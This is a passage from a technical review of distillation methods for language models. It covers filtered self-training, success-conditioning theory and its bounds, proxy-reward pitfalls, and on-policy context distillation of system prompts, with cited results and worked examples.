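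Krestnikov warns that comparing a correct answer with a single wrong one overstates a model's preference for truth. If the wrong answers take many forms, each form is rare, so the correct answer is more probable than any one of them even when the model only reproduces the frequencies in its data. In the random-error condition, the correct answer held 59% of the probability when compared with all possible wrong answers together, where pure copying would give 50%. But the splitting of wrong answers does help a student that always gives its most likely answer, and the chess models benefit in the same way.

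Majority votes among today's language models can fail because the models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which get a question wrong choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it. The benchmark did not test distillation, but a student that imitated all fifteen models equally and gave its most likely answer would be taking much the same vote.

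## Imitating only the attempts that succeeded

One model's repeated attempts can also share the kind of mistakes that defeat a majority vote. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), which analyses a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, describes problems that the model often gets wrong, giving nearly the same wrong answer each time. But anyone with a judge that recognises correct answers can train a student on the rare successes and discard the other attempts.

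With language models, a model writes several answers to each problem, a judge rejects the bad ones, and a student model trains on the rest. The student is often the same model that wrote the answers. Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced an influential early version, STaR, in 2022. They kept the chains of reasoning that led to a correct final answer, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process.

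Developers now call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning and use it on a large scale. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical agents, describes a typical case. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the developers had the model generate examples and kept the roughly one million that passed their filters. They trained a fresh copy of the model on these before a second stage of reinforcement learning.

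### Filtered and unfiltered data compared

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested whether the filter matters. They had Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, write up to eight solutions to each of about 9,000 programming questions. The same model then checked each solution in three ways, up to five times each, and rejected it after a single negative verdict. The model did worse on both coding tests than before training when it was trained on unfiltered solutions, but improved when it was trained on solutions that had passed the checks. With the final recipe, it gained 8.3 percentage points in coding, 11.1 in science and 16.7 in mathematics.

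The model had no answer key and no outside judge, so the gain presumably comes from the extra computation it used for checking. Stricter checking did not always help, because a strict filter could leave too little to train on when the model wrote only a few solutions per question.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports a similar result for Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on revisions of its own earlier attempts. Trained on 6,500 unfiltered revisions, it solved 52.9% of test puzzles, worse than the original model's first attempts. Trained on 5,900 filtered revisions instead, it solved 63.0%. The two sets are nearly the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

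Much of the benefit of filtering may come from keeping out records that would make the model worse. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the model GLM-4.6 trained on records of its own work on software projects. Training on unfiltered records lowered its average benchmark score from 0.405 to 0.205, while training on filtered records raised it only slightly, from 0.405 to 0.421.

Unfiltered training doesn't always do harm. Lee and Liang cite another 2026 study in which training on a model's own unchecked outputs improved its coding. In principle, a model that perfectly imitates all of its own outputs should not change. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, found nearly this result in a control model trained on its own independent, unfiltered solutions. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts changed by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points on three coding benchmarks.

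The share of wrong answers matters too. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered answers raised a model's score by 1.3 points. When the experimenters replaced three-quarters of the answers with wrong ones, the score ended 4.4 points below where it started.

A filtered student can also outperform a much larger teacher, though it is hard to tell how much the filter contributes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, gave a 32-billion-parameter model up to eight attempts at each training question and used its accepted answers to train an eight-billion-parameter student. When both could consult retrieved documents, the student scored 84.1% on a set of medical exam questions and the teacher 79.1%. The student also scored higher on five of the six other benchmarks. But the documents had lowered the teacher's score on the medical exam, which was 85.7% without them.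 The student had been trained with such documents, which could explain its lead.

### What a student learns from successes

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what this kind of training aims at. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Let $\pi_0$ be the teacher's policy. The success-conditioned policy $\pi_+$ gives each action the probability that the teacher took it, given that the attempt went on to succeed. By Bayes' rule,

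$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the teacher's chance of success from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its chance of success after taking action $a$ there. Actions that do better than the teacher's average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

Suppose a teacher solves a kind of problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 40% of the time. Method A succeeds in 30% of attempts and method B in 80%, so the teacher's overall success rate is

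$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.50$$

Among the successful attempts, 36% used method A and 64% used method B. A student that chooses between the methods in these proportions succeeds 62% of the time, a relative improvement of 24%.

Russo relates the size of the improvement to a quantity he calls action-influence, which measures how much the teacher's chance of success depends on which action it happens to take:

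$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_0}\,[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}$$

In the example, the variance is 0.6 × (0.3 − 0.5)² + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.06. Dividing by 0.5² gives 0.24, the same as the relative improvement. The distance between the two policies is also 0.24 if one measures it by the chi-squared divergence, which sums the squared change in each action's probability divided by its original probability:

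$$\frac{(0.36-0.6)^2}{0.6} + \frac{(0.64-0.4)^2}{0.4} = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24$$

Russo proves that these three quantities are equal at every state, where improvement means the gain from changing that one choice and leaving the rest of the attempt to the teacher. This suggests a check on training that doesn't require generating or judging new attempts. One can estimate the change in policy from the probabilities the two models assign to successful attempts already collected. If the policy has hardly changed, the success rate can't have risen much. A large change is weaker evidence of improvement, because a real student's policy can also change through training error, and Russo leaves open how well the check works in practice.

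### Why the success rate cannot fall

For a single choice, the student's success rate is the average of $Q^2$ divided by the average of $Q$, with both averages taken over the teacher's actions. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so this ratio is at least the average of $Q$, which is the teacher's success rate.

If the student makes the first choice in an attempt with many steps and the teacher makes the rest, then by the reasoning above, the chance of success is at least as high as the teacher's. The same holds if the student also makes the second choice, then the third, and so on until it makes them all. Russo concludes that exact success conditioning can't lower the success rate from any state, and that the relative gain at each state is at least its action-influence.

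The method also limits how much one round can raise an action's probability. Since $Q$ can't exceed 1, the probability can grow by a factor of at most $1/V(s)$. In states where the teacher succeeds half the time, no action can become more than twice as likely.

Caution can leave the student almost where it started. Russo gives the example of a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines that pay out with fixed probabilities. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the teacher picks each half the time. The student picks them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, so its success rate is

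$$0.495^2 + 0.505^2 = 0.50005$$

The teacher's success rate was 0.5, and always choosing the better arm would give 0.505. Success conditioning closes only 1% of that gap, although enough of the same data would clearly show which arm is better. The action-influence is only 0.0001 because the choice of arm hardly affects the outcome.

For text, the theory implies a much stronger result. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a student that exactly copies the teacher's successful answers will succeed every time on any prompt where the teacher ever succeeds. In the example with two methods, the student reached only 62% because it improved only one choice. If the remaining failures also come from the teacher's choice of tokens, exact conditioning removes them.

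Real students fall short of this, partly because they have to answer prompts they weren't trained on. If a teacher guesses on multiple-choice questions, the filter keeps its lucky guesses, and a student can memorise the right letter for each training question. But it has only learned from those examples to guess on new questions.

### How much an imperfect student can lose

Russo also limits how far an imperfect student can fall short of the exact one. Let $\Delta$ be the student's excess training loss, which is the KL divergence from the exact policy to the student over whole successful attempts. If $\rho$ denotes the success rate and $\hat\pi$ the student's policy, then

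$$|\rho(\hat\pi) - \rho(\pi_+)| \le \sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{2}}$$

In Russo's proof, $M$ is a penalty for distribution shift. It is the largest factor by which the exact student would encounter any state more often than that state appears in the successful records. Suppose a delivery company trains a new driver on records of trips that arrived on time. Most of those trips had light traffic, so the driver has few examples of how to handle heavy traffic but will face it as often as anyone else.

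Text generation involves no luck of this kind, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. An exact student that answers a given prompt therefore passes through the same states, equally often, as the successful records for that prompt, so Russo sets $M$ to 1 here. With $M = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.02$, the student's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the exact student's.

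The bound is weaker for long answers because $\Delta$ adds up over tokens. An average excess loss of 0.001 per token gives $\Delta = 0.5$ for a 500-token answer, which allows a shortfall of 50 points. At 2,000 tokens, the bound allows a shortfall of 100 points, the largest possible.

### Repeating the process

If one round of filtering helps only a little, the student can make new attempts and train again on those that succeed. Russo left open what happens over many rounds. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under mild conditions, the success rate converges to the best that any policy can achieve using only actions the original teacher sometimes takes.

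In the two-armed bandit, each exact round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. The student chooses that arm 90% of the time after 110 rounds and 99% of the time after 230. Brun and Sun show that for problems with a single choice, the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best result grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, although progress is slow when the two best actions are nearly equal. Their guarantee is weaker for longer problems in which later rewards count for less, where the number of rounds may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

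A round can also be as short as one training step, with fresh attempts collected after each step. Russo shows that each step then goes in the same direction as in REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Longer rounds reuse the same attempts for many steps, which saves money because generating and judging attempts often costs much more than training on them.

The restriction to the teacher's own actions matters in practice even for language models, which give almost any text a probability above zero, because a student can learn only from successes that turn up in the sample. If the teacher finds a solution once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. Russo warns that nothing forces repeated success conditioning to explore, so it could get stuck on a poor policy.

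*Phantom Gains* (2026) tests this limit on competition mathematics, keeping the problems and the amount of training data the same and changing only the source of the filter. Among problems that the original model had rarely or never solved, models trained on their own filtered answers solved between zero and two, whether the filter was the correct answer or the model's own majority vote. Models trained with an external teacher solved between eight and eleven.

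Fithian and colleagues found a way to widen the range of a model's attempts without an external teacher. They repeatedly showed Qwen3-4B its previous solutions to a coding problem and asked for a different one, until it had written five. They then trained the model on all five as if it had written each without seeing the others, without filtering for correctness. Across three benchmarks, the trained model solved 244 of the 600 problems that the original had not solved in 200 attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt fell, for example from 75.7% to 73.5% on one benchmark. This trade-off could suit a first stage meant to supply rare successes for a later filter, but Fithian and colleagues did not test that combination.

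### When success was luck

The guarantee that the success rate can't fall applies to success as the filter defines it. If that definition differs from what the user wants, the student can become worse at the real task.

Decision Transformers, introduced in 2021, learn from past records to predict which action an agent took, given the total reward that followed. To get good behaviour, the user specifies a high reward and the model predicts the actions that go with it. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails when rewards depend on chance.

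In their gambling example, one option always pays 1, while another pays 1 or loses 6 with equal probability. Suppose the records contain both options equally often. Among the records that ended with a reward of 1, the safe option is twice as common as the gamble. A model that asks for a reward of 1 therefore still gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is

$$\frac{2}{3} \times 1 + \frac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

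The filter kept the wins and discarded the losses, so the data don't show that the gamble is dangerous. In experiments by Paster and colleagues, a model conditioned on reward averaged −0.02 on this task, while their own method averaged 1.0. Their method groups records by the agent's actions rather than by chance outcomes, and conditions on each group's average reward.

Russo describes a way to apply success conditioning to graded rewards without this problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one can count each attempt as a success with probability equal to its reward. The success rate then equals the average reward, and all the guarantees carry over. The more common practice, return thresholding, keeps every attempt whose reward exceeds some cut-off, and it can work better or much worse.

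His example is a bandit with 100 arms, which the teacher chooses equally often. One arm has an average reward of 0.9 and nearly always gives close to that. The other 99 have an average of 0.5 and tend to give either very little or almost 1. The table shows the results for several filters, assuming the 99 arms all have the same distribution, from the middle of Russo's range.

| Filter | How often the student picks the special arm | Average reward |
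|---|---|---|
| None (the teacher) | 1.0% | .504 |
| Success with probability equal to reward | 1.8% | .507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 3.0% | .512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 0.2% | .501 |

A cut-off of 0.8 works well because rewards from the special arm exceed it 92% of the time, while rewards from the volatile arms exceed it only 30% of the time. Hardly any rewards from the special arm exceed 0.99, but about 6% of those from the volatile arms do. The strictest filter, at 0.99, therefore selects for volatility and makes the student slightly worse than its teacher.

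Russo gives an exact formula for this trade-off. He treats any substitute for the true objective as a proxy reward and compares the true gain from conditioning on the proxy with the gain from conditioning on the objective itself:

$$\frac{\text{gain using the proxy}}{\text{gain using the true objective}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}(s)}{\mathcal{I}(s)}}\;\mathrm{Corr}(A, \tilde A)$$

$A$ is how much better an action is than the teacher's average on the true objective, and $\tilde A$ is the same quantity on the proxy. The square root is large when actions differ more on the proxy than on the true objective. The correlation is high when the actions that do well on one also do well on the other. If the correlation is negative, conditioning on the proxy makes the choice of action worse than the teacher's. In the table, the ratio is about 2.6 for the cut-off of 0.8 and about −1 for the cut-off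 of 0.99. The formula also applies to a judge that accepts bad answers, since its verdicts are then only a proxy for quality.

### Hard problems drop out of the data

A filter that measures success perfectly can still skew the training data toward easy problems, because they produce more successes. If half of a teacher's attempts are at problems it solves 90% of the time and half are at problems it solves 10% of the time, 90% of the successful attempts come from the easy problems. Russo shows that filtering multiplies each state's share of the data by $V(s)/\rho$, the chance of success from that state divided by the overall success rate. In this example, the factor is 1.8 for the easy problems and 0.2 for the hard ones.

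The exact success-conditioned policy is unaffected, because it treats each prompt separately. An imperfect student could fall further short than Russo's bound allows with $M = 1$, the value for a single prompt or for prompts of equal difficulty. In this mixture, hard prompts make up half of what the student will face but only a tenth of its training data. That makes $M$ equal to 5 by the definition in Russo's proof, so the bound on the student's shortfall more than doubles.

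The distortion can hurt a student that is too simple to tell the two kinds of problem apart. Suppose a quick method solves 90% of easy problems and no hard ones, while a careful method solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. The teacher uses the quick method on easy problems and the careful one on hard problems, so it succeeds 50% of the time if the two kinds are equally common. The student can't tell them apart, so it mixes the methods in the proportions it saw in training. If it trained on all attempts, it uses the careful method half the time and succeeds 47.5% of the time. If it trained only on successes, every example it saw was correct, but it uses the careful method only a tenth of the time and its success rate falls to 45.5%.

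Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Hint Tuning* that fits this pattern. They trained a reasoning model either on 1,000 reasoning traces or on only the 421 that reached the right answer. The model trained on all the traces scored 50.0% and 53.3% on two mathematics competitions, while the model trained on only the correct ones scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The filter had removed many long traces on difficult problems, which may have shown useful ways of working even though their final answers were wrong. But the filtered set was less than half the size, and each competition has only 30 problems, so the result is suggestive at best.

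One way to get more successes on hard problems is to show the model the correct answer and ask it to write reasoning that leads there. STaR did this for problems the model had failed. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares reasoning written with and without the known answer, using the same model, problems and correctness filter. Training on reasoning written towards a known answer sharply lowered the model's accuracy. The harm came mainly from the instruction to justify the answer, not from seeing it. A correctness filter can't detect this problem because the final answers are all right. Russo's guarantee doesn't apply because the teacher didn't produce these successes under ordinary conditions.

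A safer remedy is to limit how much each problem contributes. *SlimSearcher* (2026), a study of web research agents, has the teacher try each query four times. It drops queries on which the teacher always succeeds or always fails, and keeps only the most efficient successful attempt at each of the others. In the example above, the problems with a 90% success rate and those with a 10% success rate would contribute equally, because both have about a 34% chance of a mixed result in four attempts. However, about two-thirds of the hard problems would still drop out because all four attempts at them fail.

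## A system prompt trained into a model's weights

A student can also learn from a prompted model without a judge to filter its outputs. Many language models run with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before the user's input. The model has to process these instructions each time, and they take up part of the limited amount of text it can handle at once. Context distillation trains the model to behave the same way without the prompt. In 2026, researchers reported that several students trained this way scored higher than their teacher, the same model with the prompt, even though the training data still included the teacher's failures.

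### The prompt as an upper limit

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the technique. Their prompt consisted of fourteen invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They trained the model to minimise

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text and $p_\theta$ is the student. Training on the text of the prompt itself would have a different effect. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt expects 64 to come next, but a model trained on that list doesn't expect a new text to start with 64.

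The distilled model seemed slightly worse than the prompted one. Contractors preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation reduced quality.

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) extended the method to task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. They describe the teacher's performance as generally an upper bound on the student's, except when one student learns from several prompts at once. Most of their results fit this. On ten language tasks, the prompted teacher scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, while the student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after. In one experiment, though, the student did slightly better: a teacher that wrote out its working added eight-digit numbers correctly 93% of the time, and a student trained to give only the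 final answer was correct 95% of the time.

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) makes the same point more strongly, calling the prompted model the theoretical upper limit of context distillation, but that is true only of a perfect copy.

### How the on-policy method works

In the older method, the prompted teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. The student therefore practises only on the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue from its own, including its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had the student write the training text instead. Each training step works as follows:

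1. The student answers a batch of questions without the prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model receives the prompt, the question and the student's answer. It writes nothing itself, but at each position in the answer it computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The training program measures the reverse KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's at each position, and averages it over the answer.
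4. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce this average, and the updated student answers the next batch.

For a question $x$, a prompt $c$ and an answer $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. To save computation, Ye and colleagues include only the 256 tokens that the student considers most likely at each position.

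The direction of the divergence matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher chooses among three answers, and compare two imperfect students:

| | Teacher | Spread-out student | Concentrated student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | .80 | .50 | .98 |
| Answer B | .19 | .25 | .01 |
| Answer C | .01 | .25 | .01 |
| Divergence from teacher to student | | 0.29 | 0.40 |
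| Reverse divergence | | 0.64 | 0.17 |

The older method uses the divergence from teacher to student, which favors the spread-out student because the concentrated one gives answer B almost no probability. The reverse divergence favors the concentrated student because the spread-out one gives a quarter of its probability to answer C, which the teacher almost never gives.

If A is correct, the concentrated student is right 98% of the time and the teacher 80%. Like low-temperature sampling in the chess models, this concentration raises accuracy when the teacher's most likely answer is right and lowers it when that answer is wrong. But a student that can match the teacher exactly can reach zero divergence in either direction, so the choice of direction does not guarantee a gain.

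### How large the gains are

Ye and colleagues distilled one system prompt for multiple-choice medical questions and another for safety classification, which here means deciding whether a text is offensive or hateful. They also tested mathematics problems and two text-based games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. For the mathematics problems and games, the prompt was a set of notes a model had written about its earlier attempts. Ye and colleagues chose the notes that worked best on separate problems.

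The table shows accuracy in per cent, or the share of games won. The last column shows the on-policy student's lead over the prompted model divided by the standard error of the difference, treating the two scores as independent.

| Task and model | No prompt | Prompt | Older distillation | On-policy distillation | Lead over prompt, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 | 3.5 |
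| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 1.6 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 | 3.1 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 5.1 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 | 1.6 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 2.0 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 1.2 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 | 0.9 |
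| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 | 1.1 |

The medical and safety tests had 500 questions each. For Llama-3.2-3B on the medical questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.664 \times 0.336}{500} + \frac{0.763 \times 0.237}{500}} \approx 0.028$$

so a lead of 9.9 points is about 3.5 standard errors. The games are much less certain because each test had only 128 of them. Since both models faced the same questions, the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller than these.

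Both kinds of distillation beat the prompt in all nine rows, so reverse KL can't be the whole explanation. On safety classification with Llama-3.2-3B, the older method did as well as the new one.

Ye and colleagues chose which version of the student to report in a way that favours it, since the prompted model had no versions to choose from. They saved the student every two steps during 50 steps of training, about 25 versions in all. They reported the version with the highest test accuracy for the games and mathematics, and the average of the three best for the system prompts.

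If all 25 versions were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score on 128 games would be almost nine points above that version's true win rate, which is more than either lead in the games. On 500 questions, the average of the best three scores would be about three points too high. The real inflation is probably smaller, because successive versions of a model are similar, but it could account for much of the lead in the rows where the lead is 1.6 standard errors or less.

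In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran the method with Ye and colleagues' code and averaged the last three saved versions rather than the best ones. Across four models and the same two question-answering tasks, the student beat the prompted model in only one of eight settings, Llama-3.2-3B on the medical questions, by 1.6 points. In the other seven, it trailed by 0.3 to 2.5 points. Each setting had only one training run, and most of these differences are within about one standard error, so the student seems to have roughly matched the prompted model.

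On the medical questions, the two sets of results differ mostly in the prompted models' scores. Wang and colleagues used the same prompts as Ye and colleagues for the two Llama models, but the prompted models scored 73.2% and 79.2%, about seven points higher than in Ye and colleagues' tests. The students scored 74.8% and 77.1%, close to the original results. The prompted models may have scored higher because Wang and colleagues always took the most likely token. If Ye and colleagues sampled the answers instead, random error would have lowered the prompted models' scores, and a student with a more concentrated output distribution would have lost less.

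In the rerun, with Qwen3-4B as both teacher and student, the student won more Sokoban games than the prompted model (51.8% against 43.0%) but fewer Frozen Lake games (63.8% against 75.8%).

### What the student learned

Selecting successes can't explain any gain, because the student trained on all its answers, right or wrong. Ye and colleagues point out that the student also trained on task inputs that the prompted model never saw. Those inputs came without correct answers, but 50 rounds of practice could still teach a model to keep to the required format or finish within the length limit. The unprompted Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7% on safety classification, where every answer is yes or no. That is well below what guessing would give on a balanced test, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. Some of the prompted model's errors may also have been responses without a usable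 answer.

To isolate the effect of practice, it is better to give the teacher a prompt with no useful content than to remove its prompt. Without a prompt, the teacher and student would start out identical, so there would be nothing to learn. Wang and colleagues' rerun happens to include such a control, because their automatic search for a good medical prompt for Qwen3-8B ended with "You are a helpful assistant." The model scored 71.2% without this prompt, 71.4% with it and 69.3% after distillation, so practice on medical questions did not help, at least in this case.

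Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more deliberate control on competition mathematics in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*. The teacher's context was usually a correct solution to the problem the student was attempting. They replaced it with solutions to other problems, general examples of good reasoning, or wrong solutions. Accuracy still rose substantially in each case, and solutions to other problems sometimes worked better than a correct solution to the student's own problem. Like the random weights in the studies of clinicians, this control keeps the procedure and removes the knowledge that supposedly made it work.

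They also tried instructions with no mathematical content. Telling the teacher to be brief raised the student's average accuracy by 17.5 percentage points, and telling it to commit to one approach without backtracking raised it by 16.9. Both gains were larger than the 10.6 points from correct solutions. Telling the teacher to question every step raised accuracy by 1.7 points.

Hao and colleagues suggest that much of the gain comes from lower entropy, meaning that the teacher concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. The two successful instructions greatly lowered the teacher's entropy, which the student could then copy. But correct solutions hardly lowered it and still produced a gain of 10.6 points, so entropy is at most part of the explanation. Sampling the original model at a lower temperature would take little compute and show how much of the gain requires training.

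These gains cast doubt on the idea that the student absorbed the content of its teacher's context. But they are relative to the unprompted model, so they don't show that the student outperformed a model given the same context. A model told to be brief might have improved just as much without distillation.

Not every context helps, either. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) varied the context given to the teacher while training Qwen3-4B. The table gives the student's average accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

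| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 23.2 |
| The solution to the same problem | 30.8 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5 |
| One fixed algebra problem with its solution | 35.8 |
| The same algebra problem with an error in the solution | 36.0 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 |
| Only the final answer to the same problem | 18.7 |
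| The sum 1 + 1, worked out | 5.2 |
| Nothing | 1.2 |

A single worked example was enough, even with a mistake in it, but physics solutions and a trivial sum left the model worse than before. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial mathematical solution changes how the teacher behaves, whether or not it reveals the answer. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences mean little. The condition in the last row should have changed almost nothing, since the teacher started out the same as the student. The collapse to 1.2% suggests that the training was unstable, which also makes the other low scores harder to interpret.

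The teacher can also differ from the student in how it reasons. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, used a teacher in thinking mode, which sets a model up to reason at length before answering, and a student that practised answering directly. They then tested the student in thinking mode. On problems like those in training, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points when the teacher saw no solution and 3.1 points when it saw a polished one. The 1.3-point difference did not remain statistically significant after a correction for testing six kinds of context. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, likewise found that more information doesn't always make a better teacher. The best kind of context varied with the task and the student's size.

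All this fits the view that on-policy distillation mostly makes a model more likely to do what it can already do. Hao and colleagues tested this by grouping problems according to how often the student solved them in 128 attempts. On problems the student never solved, the on-policy method helped only marginally, while the older method, in which the teacher writes the text, helped substantially. The on-policy teacher can only give feedback on what the student writes, so a student that never begins a correct solution gets little useful feedback about the later steps.

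A second experiment supports this explanation. Hao and colleagues taught a model invented facts with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. With the older method, the model learned them all quickly. With the on-policy method, it learned the shortest first and the longest last, as expected if a student must get the beginning of an answer right before it can learn the rest. The on-policy method is therefore better suited to prompts that change a model's manner or approach than to prompts that supply new facts.

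### What happens when the prompt returns

Wang and colleagues found that restoring the system prompt after distillation made the student worse in 8 of 14 settings, although one would expect it to be harmless because the student has already learned from the prompt. An operator might still keep the prompt as a precaution, or a user might paste similar instructions into a conversation.

After distillation, Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8% of the medical questions correctly without the prompt, but only 65.3% when the prompt was restored. Of the questions it had answered correctly without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong with it. Restoring the prompt also lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate on Frozen Lake from 63.8% to 52.6%. But on safety classification, it raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5%, which suggests that distillation had not captured the prompt's full benefit.

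This can happen because the training loss compares the student with the teacher only when the student has no prompt, so nothing controls how the changed weights and the prompt will interact.

Wang and colleagues call the share of correct answers that turn wrong "harm". This is a good measure for the medical and safety questions, where the model always gives its most likely answer. It is less reliable for the games and mathematics, because a model that samples its answers may fail on a second attempt with or without the prompt. On mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B had a harm rate of 15.9% even though its accuracy was 61.7% without the prompt and 61.6% with it. Much of that harm must be ordinary variation between attempts.

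Their remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

The new term penalises the student for answering differently with the prompt than without it. It holds the answer without the prompt fixed, so only the behaviour with the prompt moves towards the other. The weight $\beta$ was 0.5 in most experiments, and the term adds one more pass through the model per training step.

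Wang and colleagues also show that restoring the prompt can change the success rate by at most the square root of half this divergence, if the divergence is measured over whole answers. A divergence of 0.005 would allow a change of up to five percentage points.

The remedy reduced harm in 12 of the 14 settings, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. For Llama-3.2-3B on the medical questions, harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, and accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%. Accuracy without the prompt hardly changed.

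But anchoring also removes any benefit the prompt still has. A 1.7-billion-parameter student that had learned Frozen Lake from a larger teacher won 73.4% of games without the prompt and 86.5% with it. With anchoring, it won 74.5% without the prompt and 70.1% with it. An operator who intends to keep the prompt should therefore test the student with and without it before using anchoring.

### Losses in long reasoning

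Distillation can also damage a model's ability to reason at length. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models in thinking mode, using a teacher that could see the full solution to each problem. All five became less accurate on three mathematics competitions, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

The teacher's access to the solution seems to lower the student's accuracy. When a larger teacher without the solution trained Qwen3-1.7B, the student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher could see the solution, it fell to 35.0%. The training answers were equally short in both cases, so their length can't explain the difference.

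The damage appeared mainly when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the students did about as well as the original models or better. With 32,000 or more, they only matched the original models or did worse, and their answers were much shorter. The teacher had access to the solution, so it could give short answers that were usually right. The students learned to give short answers too, but without having the solution.

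Kaur and colleagues trace this to points where the reasoning could continue in several ways. A teacher that has the answer assigns less probability to words such as "wait" or "maybe", which often come before a model checks or corrects itself. After training, the students used fewer such words, even after adjusting for their shorter answers.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the loss but doubt this explanation. For the same problems and contexts, training on short, direct answers improved the student and training on long reasoning made it worse, even though the teacher discouraged words of self-correction in both cases. When Zhang and colleagues relaxed the training pressure on those words, the student's use of them barely changed. The cause remains open because the short and long answers also differed in how much of each answer the teacher supervised.

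The loss is smaller when the teacher is given less information about the specific problem. Kaur and colleagues found milder damage when the teacher was given only the final answer. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, the context for mathematics was general advice, such as to identify the type of problem before calculating. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in thinking mode rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. Most system prompts are closer to general advice than to a worked solution, but an instruction to be brief or never to backtrack could still train the model to stop checking its work.

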